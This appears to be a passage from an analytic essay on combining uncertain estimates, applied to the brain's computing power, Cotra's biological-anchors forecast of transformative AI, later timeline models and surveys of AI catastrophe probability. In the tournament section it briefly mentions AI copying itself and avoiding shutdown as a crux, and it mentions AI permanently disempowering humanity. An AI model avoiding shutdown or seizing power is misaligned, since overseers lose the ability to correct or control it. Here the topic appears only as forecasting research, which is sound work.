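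The average also depends on which simulations count as estimates. If the upper extreme is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating individual molecules, 10^43, the geometric mean rises to 3 × 10^27.

Using more estimates doesn't solve the problem. The estimates for matching the brain's performance from Moravec (10^14), Drexler (10^15, his upper limit) and Carlsmith (10^15) have a geometric mean of 5 × 10^14. The three levels of emulation that the workshop considered most plausible (10^18, 10^22 and 10^25) have a geometric mean of 5 × 10^21. The geometric mean of all six is 1.5 × 10^18. If each group's own mean is right, that is about 3,000 times too high for matching the brain's performance and 3,000 times too low for emulating it.

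A linear pool would keep the two groups' estimates distinct, but it would treat them as rival theories, each with a 50% chance of being right, when both could be right. The remedy is to separate the questions before combining the estimates.

### Is FLOP/s the right measure?

A computer also needs enough memory, and it has to move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse data that his brain simulation required, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and communication are adequate, so a machine that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s might still be unable to perform the tasks the brain can.

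Some operations also need far fewer resources in one kind of hardware than in another. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only four to eight in an analogue one, which represents numbers by the strength of a current. If the brain uses similar shortcuts, a digital computer might need many FLOPs to imitate something the brain does with very few resources. Conversely, multiplying two long numbers takes a person many spikes but a computer only one FLOP.

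A reader commenting on AI Impacts' page takes the objection further. Simulating a few large molecules and the molecules around them requires a powerful computer, while a cheap modern processor can perfectly imitate the Z80, a simple chip from the 1970s. Yet the molecules don't do more useful computing than the Z80. This is a good reason not to treat the computing power needed to simulate the brain as a measure of what the brain achieves, but the objection is weaker against estimates that start from the tasks the brain performs.

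### Hardware without software

Having enough computing power does not mean knowing how to use it. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Ordinary computers have more than enough power to simulate so few cells, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

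AI developers have made more progress by training systems to perform tasks than by copying brains. In 2020, Carlsmith's examples of tasks included solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. AI systems can now do work of this kind, so researchers can calculate how much computation such tasks take without knowing anything about neurons.

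A language model uses roughly two FLOPs per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second therefore needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. If it can solve a problem only by making 1,000 attempts at once, it needs 10^16 FLOP/s. Such figures set an upper limit on the computing power a task requires only if the model can do that task, and Carlsmith's question also covered the brain's part in skills such as neurosurgery.

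Training a system takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimates mainly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra's study of when training advanced AI systems would become feasible.

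## The computation needed to train transformative AI

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power became an input to a larger forecast. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a company could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the necessary computation in six ways. The lowest estimate has a median of about 10^28 FLOP and the highest about 10^41, 13 orders of magnitude apart. (These figures count every operation in a training run, not operations per second.)

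Cotra alone made all six estimates. Each follows from a different assumption about which natural process AI training resembles, and Cotra gave each assumption a probability, as evaluators do on a logic tree.

### Six comparisons with nature

Two of the estimates count computation in nature directly. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in the billion seconds, about 32 years, that a child takes to grow into a productive adult. Cotra multiplied this lifetime figure by 1,000 because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, roughly the figure for a nematode worm. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

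The other four estimates start from the AI model and use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples it must learn from, where α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run research projects might need months of experience to get it.

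Three of these four estimates assume a neural network like those of 2020, scaled up to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second (ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain) and about 3 × 10^14 parameters. They differ only in the horizon, which has a median of 32 seconds, 9 hours or one year. The fourth assumes the model needs only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes, but has a horizon of years.

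| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Chance that this or something cheaper is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | No figure | 10% | |

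A widely read summary by the research group Epoch AI assigns a weight of 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long horizon, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's report. The Alignment Newsletter warned in 2020 that the numbers in Cotra's draft were still changing, which may explain the difference.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra set the weights from the top down. She first gave a 90% chance that repeating evolution's computation, or less, would be enough. AI systems had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than Cotra's figure for one second of evolution. She then gave an 80% chance that the computation for the long-horizon network, or less, would be enough, and divided that 80% among the five hypotheses requiring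 the least computation. As with Carlsmith's estimates, a route requiring more computation therefore matters only if every route requiring less fails.

Cotra also adjusted her estimates because no company had yet trained transformative AI. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have done so already, because that much computation was affordable and the profits would have been enormous. She therefore removed all probability below 10^23 FLOP and part of the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others, and it raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Sandberg and colleagues used the lack of any detected alien civilizations in much the same way.

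The weights remain personal judgments, and Cotra thought other people's could reasonably differ. She thought someone could defend a 25% chance that even evolution's computation would be too little, and she could see how someone might give only a one-in-three chance that the long-horizon network, or a route needing less computation, would be enough. A person who held both views would have a median of about 10^41 FLOP, more than a million times the table's median of 3 × 10^34.

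Another objection is that the hypotheses should not compete. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes David Roodman's proposal for a single framework with two levels of training, one corresponding to an animal's learning during its life and the other to evolution. A reader replied that Cotra was estimating the chance that the first achievable transformative AI would look like A, B or C, so a weighted mixture was appropriate. Comments on the same post also discuss other rules. The date would be the latest of the separate dates if transformative AI had to meet every condition, and the earliest if meeting any one were enough. A precision-weighted average would make sense if the estimates were noisy measurements of one quantity, but a one-year horizon is not a noisy measurement of a 32-second horizon.

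### Averaging the six medians

Without the last 10%, the weights add up to 90%, so each must be divided by 0.9 before averaging. The weighted geometric mean of the six medians is then 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP. The weighted arithmetic mean is 1.1 × 10^40 FLOP, about 300,000 times as high. The evolution hypothesis accounts for 99.8% of the arithmetic mean, so the other five medians could all be wrong by a factor of ten without noticeably changing the result. Epoch AI's version of the weights would raise the geometric mean to 9 × 10^34 FLOP, a small change on this scale.

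The arithmetic mean therefore depends on the figure that Cotra had studied least. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects alternatives to that figure. Some critics wanted to add the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Others estimated how much computation the sunlight that has reached the Earth could power. The table shows how the averages change if one of these figures replaces Cotra's.

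| Basis of the evolution estimate | FLOP | Weighted geometric mean | Weighted arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human body uses energy | 2 × 10^40 | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^39 |
| Cotra's count of animals | 10^41 | 3.5 × 10^34 | 10^40 |
| Sunlight, used at Landauer's limit | 10^45 | 10^35 | 10^44 |
| Simulation of every molecule on Earth | 10^60 | 5 × 10^36 | 10^59 |

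Ahuja and Schmidt also cite an argument by Ege Erdil that could add up to six orders of magnitude. Intelligent observers can exist only where evolution produced intelligence, so the Earth may have been unusually lucky, and repeating the process might take far more tries.

Both means also leave out the hypothesis that training would take more computation than any of the anchors. A geometric mean could include this hypothesis only if someone assigned it a number. Assigning it 10^50 FLOP would give a mean of 10^36, and assigning it 10^100 would give 10^41. Cotra avoided the problem by mixing whole distributions, which is a linear pool. The last 10% of the probability then represents needing more computation than any of the anchors, and Cotra assumed that in this case nobody would develop transformative AI before 2100.

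### Turning computation into dates

The forecast was meant to produce a date, and dates depend on how quickly computation becomes available. Analysts use the term effective computation for the amount of computation in a training run, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If developers have C now and the amount grows g-fold every year, they reach a requirement R after

t = log₁₀(R/C) ÷ log₁₀(g) years

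If the computation available for training grows by a constant percentage each year, the time until it meets a requirement is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude still to go. Averaging the logarithms of the requirements is then the same as averaging the dates when they would be met. This is a reason to use the geometric mean that didn't apply to the vacuum energy, where nobody had cause to care about the average logarithm.

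The next table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and uses two growth rates from a later review of the forecast, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year.

| Hypothesis | Orders of magnitude above 10^23 | Year, with 3.6-fold growth | Year, with 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10.5 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
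| Long horizon | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 17 | 2051 | 2037 |

At 3.6-fold annual growth, estimates that differ by a factor of ten trillion imply dates 23 years apart. At 10.7-fold growth, the dates are 13 years apart. Twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. Choosing the wrong growth rate therefore moves the date by ten years, as much as an error of 5.5 orders of magnitude in the computation required would at the slower rate.

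Cotra's own dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column. Epoch AI reports that her combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled a median of about 2050. Her dates were later partly because she expected slower growth after 2025. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Multiplied together, these trends give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years.

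She also expected the trends to end. Spending could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, and prices would stop falling after six orders of magnitude. With these limits, the computation required by the most demanding hypotheses may never become affordable. Their dates are then infinite, so the average date is undefined and only the median and other percentiles are meaningful.

### Why the forecast now looks too late

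In the blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's method was largely sound but that one parameter made its answer wrong. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices, but not that companies would also run training for longer. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra had assumed. Multiplied by the 3.6-fold growth in computation itself, this gives the 10.7-fold growth in effective computation shown in the table. Alexander says Cotra had expected only 3.6-fold growth, although Cotra's doubling times after 2025 imply even less.

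Cotra had admitted that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify photographs. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, or about 1.7 times less each year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimize directly for a system that nobody had built. Later work found that measured progress varies by about a factor of ten between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and faster on the hard tasks at the frontier. Even the unadjusted 1.7-fold rate is well below the threefold rate.

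The same correction affects a later version of the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model, the date became 2030.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a still higher estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, that would multiply effective computation by about 22 every year and cover twelve orders of magnitude in nine years. On these figures, better algorithms contribute more to the growth than additional computation does, which fits poorly with Alexander's view that the improvement since 2020 has come mainly from giant data centres.

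These figures allow a rough comparison with Cotra's scale, which counts computation at the efficiency of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, one operation in 2026 is equivalent to about 730 in 2020. If it grows sixfold every year, one operation is equivalent to about 47,000. A training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to either 7 × 10^28 or 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Both figures are above the lifetime median and below the short-horizon one. They differ by a factor of 64 because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

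Crox could check the growth rates against data, but nobody can yet check how much computation transformative AI requires. The corrected date of 2030 seems right to Alexander because it agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but those forecasters could be wrong. If the requirement is far above 10^35 FLOP, a forecast that corrects only the growth rates would be too early.

Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not the length of the tasks it can complete. A model might learn mostly by predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take days, a possibility Cotra had allowed for. By the rough comparison above, a training run of 10^26 operations would also still be below the short-horizon median.

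Other critics had noticed earlier that the model depended on growth. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and remarked in passing on how little research supported the forecast of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. If she had given half the probability to each rate in the table, even a known requirement of 10^35 FLOP would have produced two dates ten years apart. She spread the probability over 13 orders of magnitude of requirements but treated the more important uncertainty, about growth rates, as if it were small. Alexander says the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median.

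### Whether the extreme anchors cancel out

Many readers thought it absurd to include the neurons of nematode worms in a forecast about AI. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because the high and low ones cancel out. They do roughly cancel when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The lifetime and evolution medians are about 6.5 orders of magnitude below and above the medium-horizon median, and the short- and long-horizon medians are about 3.5 below and above it. The weighted geometric mean of all six hypotheses' medians is 3.5 × 10^34, almost the same as the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. Weighting the six equally lowers the mean only to 2 × 10^34.

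Changing the weights also has little effect. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hobbhahn cut evolution's weight from 10% to 3%. If those 7 percentage points went to the medium horizon, the geometric mean would fall to about 10^34, which would move the date by only one year at 3.6-fold growth. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI, but that estimate also reflected other changes to the model.

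Critics reply that even if the errors cancel out, an analyst willing to include a meaningless anchor might have made equally bad choices in the plausible ones. If a doctor averaged a patient's blood test with two horoscopes, one cheerful and one gloomy, the result might match the blood test, but the patient would still have good reason to distrust the doctor and to wonder how the laboratory had done the test.

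The criticism is a good reason to examine the medium-horizon estimate separately. That estimate doesn't depend on nematodes, but it does depend on Carlsmith's figure for the brain, on the assumption that data requirements will grow as they had for earlier models, and on a horizon of about nine hours. Cotra called the horizon "currently my biggest source of uncertainty". Also, the low and high hypotheses cancel only in their effect on the centre of the forecast. The two that require the least computation account for most of the probability of an early date, so deleting them because they balance the highest ones would remove the part of the forecast most relevant to near-term decisions.

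In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considers the highest anchor, evolution, very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection. On his blog Cold Takes, he stresses that even the most demanding milestones will probably become affordable this century. On this reading, the evolution anchor is an approximate ceiling on the computation required, and averaging a ceiling with central estimates makes as little sense here as it did for the brain.

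### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Someone in 1900 could not have used gains in engine power to predict when people would build aeroplanes, because people still lacked the design. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

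Yudkowsky's argument uses the earliest of several dates instead of their average. Suppose that scaling up existing methods and inventing new ones are independent routes, and that each has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2040. A forecaster who thinks only one of the two routes can work, and isn't sure which, should put the chance of success by 2040 at 50%. If either route would be enough, the chance is 75%. Cotra's mixture covered uncertainty about how much computation the methods of 2020 would need and steady improvements to those methods, so it left out most of the chance of a different method succeeding unexpectedly early.

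*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique attacks assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make, including assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed. The reply also distinguishes the report's estimates of computation from a forecast that takes everything into account. Epoch AI's summary supports this distinction, reporting that Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would find other routes.

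Dates earlier than 2050 now look more plausible, as Yudkowsky expected, but Alexander sees only faster progress within the old paradigm, not a new one of the kind Yudkowsky described. The main candidate for a new paradigm is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, a technique introduced around 2024. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count. Some critics think it is exactly what Yudkowsky meant, because it improved capabilities without a matching increase in training computation. Yudkowsky could therefore have been right about the date but overestimated the importance of a new paradigm.

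### Three methods that agree

Forecasters have since started to measure AI systems directly instead of comparing them with brains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the older approach to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. The latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, published in mid-2026, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI, so the group's dates are not directly comparable with Cotra's. The group also assumes that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible.

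The group's model still asks when effective computation will reach a required level, but it estimates that level from three present-day trends:

- Coding speed-up is the factor by which AI makes programmers at AI companies faster.
- Revenue is the annual income of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities.
- Task length is how long a programming task takes a person if AI can complete it half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

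In a simplified version of the speed-up method, the forecasters assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This points to the spring of 2028.

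The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. In a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic, the geometric mean of the answers was 4-fold, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study gave a range with a low end of 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Using 1.04 as the current speed-up would lengthen the wait to about 44 months.

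Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines them in a mixture, as Cotra did with the anchors. The group gives the most weight to the coding speed-up, because its threshold for an Automated Coder is clearer than those of the other two. Nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be, and forecasters disagree about how quickly the trend will accelerate. Researchers can measure task length more easily, though.

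All three methods gave similar dates. When estimates agree, the choice of weights and pooling rule, linear or otherwise, hardly matters. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had reached the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident in it.

The more independent the methods are, the more confidence their agreement deserves. Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 1.9 years, hardly better than a single method.

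The correlation between the three methods is probably high. All three use the same model of how effective computation will grow, so if growth slows more than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. Better AI models also increase coding speed, revenue and task length, so the three trends partly reflect the same progress. The same people chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, saw the results of the simplified speed-up model before setting his parameters for that method.

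Kokotajlo adds a fourth check, which compares real events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group published earlier. He estimates that progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would mean the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would give early 2028, closer to the other methods, so how well the results agree depends partly on this estimate. The comparison uses evidence about how the world has changed, but the same group wrote the scenario.

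In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. The causes included a new version of METR's measurements, results for newly released AI models and revised parameter estimates. The shift is larger than the difference that most choices of weights would make, though it does not show that the new date is wrong.

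Although the methods agreed, Kokotajlo's two colleagues made less confident forecasts than the model did. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same when an earlier model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, choosing 2030 instead, and he still thinks that was the better forecast. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

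## The probability of an AI catastrophe

Cotra forecast when AI will transform the world. Whether AI will then kill or permanently disempower humanity is a separate question, and published probabilities range from one in five million to above 99%. Epidemiologists eventually observed the death toll from vCJD, but nobody will ever observe the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the event will either happen or not.

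### Who gives which number

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* adds that Hubinger considers "the risk from present models" low. He worries about superintelligence, which AI might reach by building smarter versions of itself. Axios also reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% in 2025, though for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction.

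Some warnings come without a number. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Meaningful" is no clearer than "likely", and members of the Environmental Protection Agency's science board disagreed by four orders of magnitude about what "likely" meant.

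Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to about 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad, asked for the same probability, gave 0.00002%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given figures above 99%. The table also includes a recent survey of 59 people at a summit on existential risk and two medians that Hadshar reports from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

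| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 0.00002% |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith's first estimate | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | About 2036 | Above 10% |
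| Median summit attendee | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (range 5% to 95%) |
| Yampolskiy | Destruction of humanity | Within a century | Above 99% |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different events. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times the figure for near-extinction. The estimates were also made at different times. Hubinger's 10% is more than 300 times what the median superforecaster gave in 2022 for extinction by 2050, but part of that gap reflects four years of substantial progress in AI. Neither explains why Carlsmith and Thorstad differ by a factor of 250,000, since they considered the same event and deadline.

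### Five estimates and three averages

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%. The table shows three averages of these estimates, and how each average changes if the lowest or highest estimate becomes more extreme.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 99% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| Lowest changed to 1 in 100 million | 32% | 10% | 1.6% |
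| Highest changed to 99.99% | 32% | 10% | 20% |

The two highest estimates make up 93% of the arithmetic mean, which barely changes whether the lowest estimate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on that choice. Yet few people can explain why they chose 1 in 100 million for an unprecedented event instead of 1 in 10,000, and someone who just means "practically impossible" could write either.

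### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could narrow the disagreement. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The Institute paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

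Nobody can reward an accurate forecast of extinction after the event. For questions about years after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
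| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' median probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 and a factor of eight for 2100. The spread within each group was much wider. Among superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Those zeros also rule out a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the result zero.

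Very low estimates can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it used percentages. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* wondered whether experts' answers would shift too. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a shift of two orders of magnitude would affect the combined estimate more than most choices of averaging rule.

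*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after debate, and the Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views and worried less about embarrassment when the outcome was decades away. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

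Some participants blamed the format instead. They argued with strangers in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

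Performance weighting would need evidence of which participants deserve more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on those 38 questions. Among experts, accuracy on them had no clear relationship with forecasts of long-term risk.

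Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's answers, favour the lower estimates. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. But guessing what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting the next 80 years. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which could simply mean that they knew one another.

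### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics included nine superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the skeptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap.

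The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the typical pair.

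An invented example shows how such a question works. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% would move to 25% if METR found these abilities and to 15% if it did not, and thinks the two results equally likely. A skeptic at 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance that METR will find them, and would move to 0.75% if it did and to 0.05% if it did not. Each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is, as it should be for anyone who doesn't yet know what they will learn.

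| Result by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| METR finds the abilities | 25% | 0.75% | 24.3 | 33 |
| METR does not find them | 15% | 0.05% | 15.0 | 300 |

The finding moves the two estimates further apart in percentage points but closer together as a ratio, and a failure to find the abilities does the reverse. The Institute measured the gap in percentage points, where even a sixfold increase in the skeptic's estimate makes little difference.

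The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. Over that period, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Both groups also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events, but the skeptics' median date was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous rather than whether it will.

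### Multiplying uncertain steps

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI risk. It put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI was developed, and said that an estimate below 3% would be a major change. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argued for 1.6%, using the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to the Drake equation.

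Bates, a health economist, adapted Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe and asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. An AI is "aligned" if it pursues the goals its developers intended.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% |
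| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI encounters situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. The products lean towards low values because a low answer can shrink the product far more than a high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% brings the product down to 0.8%, and changing another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%. Bates summarized the 5,000 products with the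 geometric mean of their odds, which was 1.6%, and argued that AI researchers had overestimated the risk because they ignored this asymmetry.

Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the averaging rule. The averages in the table are also geometric means of odds, and the effect of that rule depends on when the analyst applies it:

| Procedure | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
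| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Multiply random answers, then average the products | 1.6% | 9.7% |
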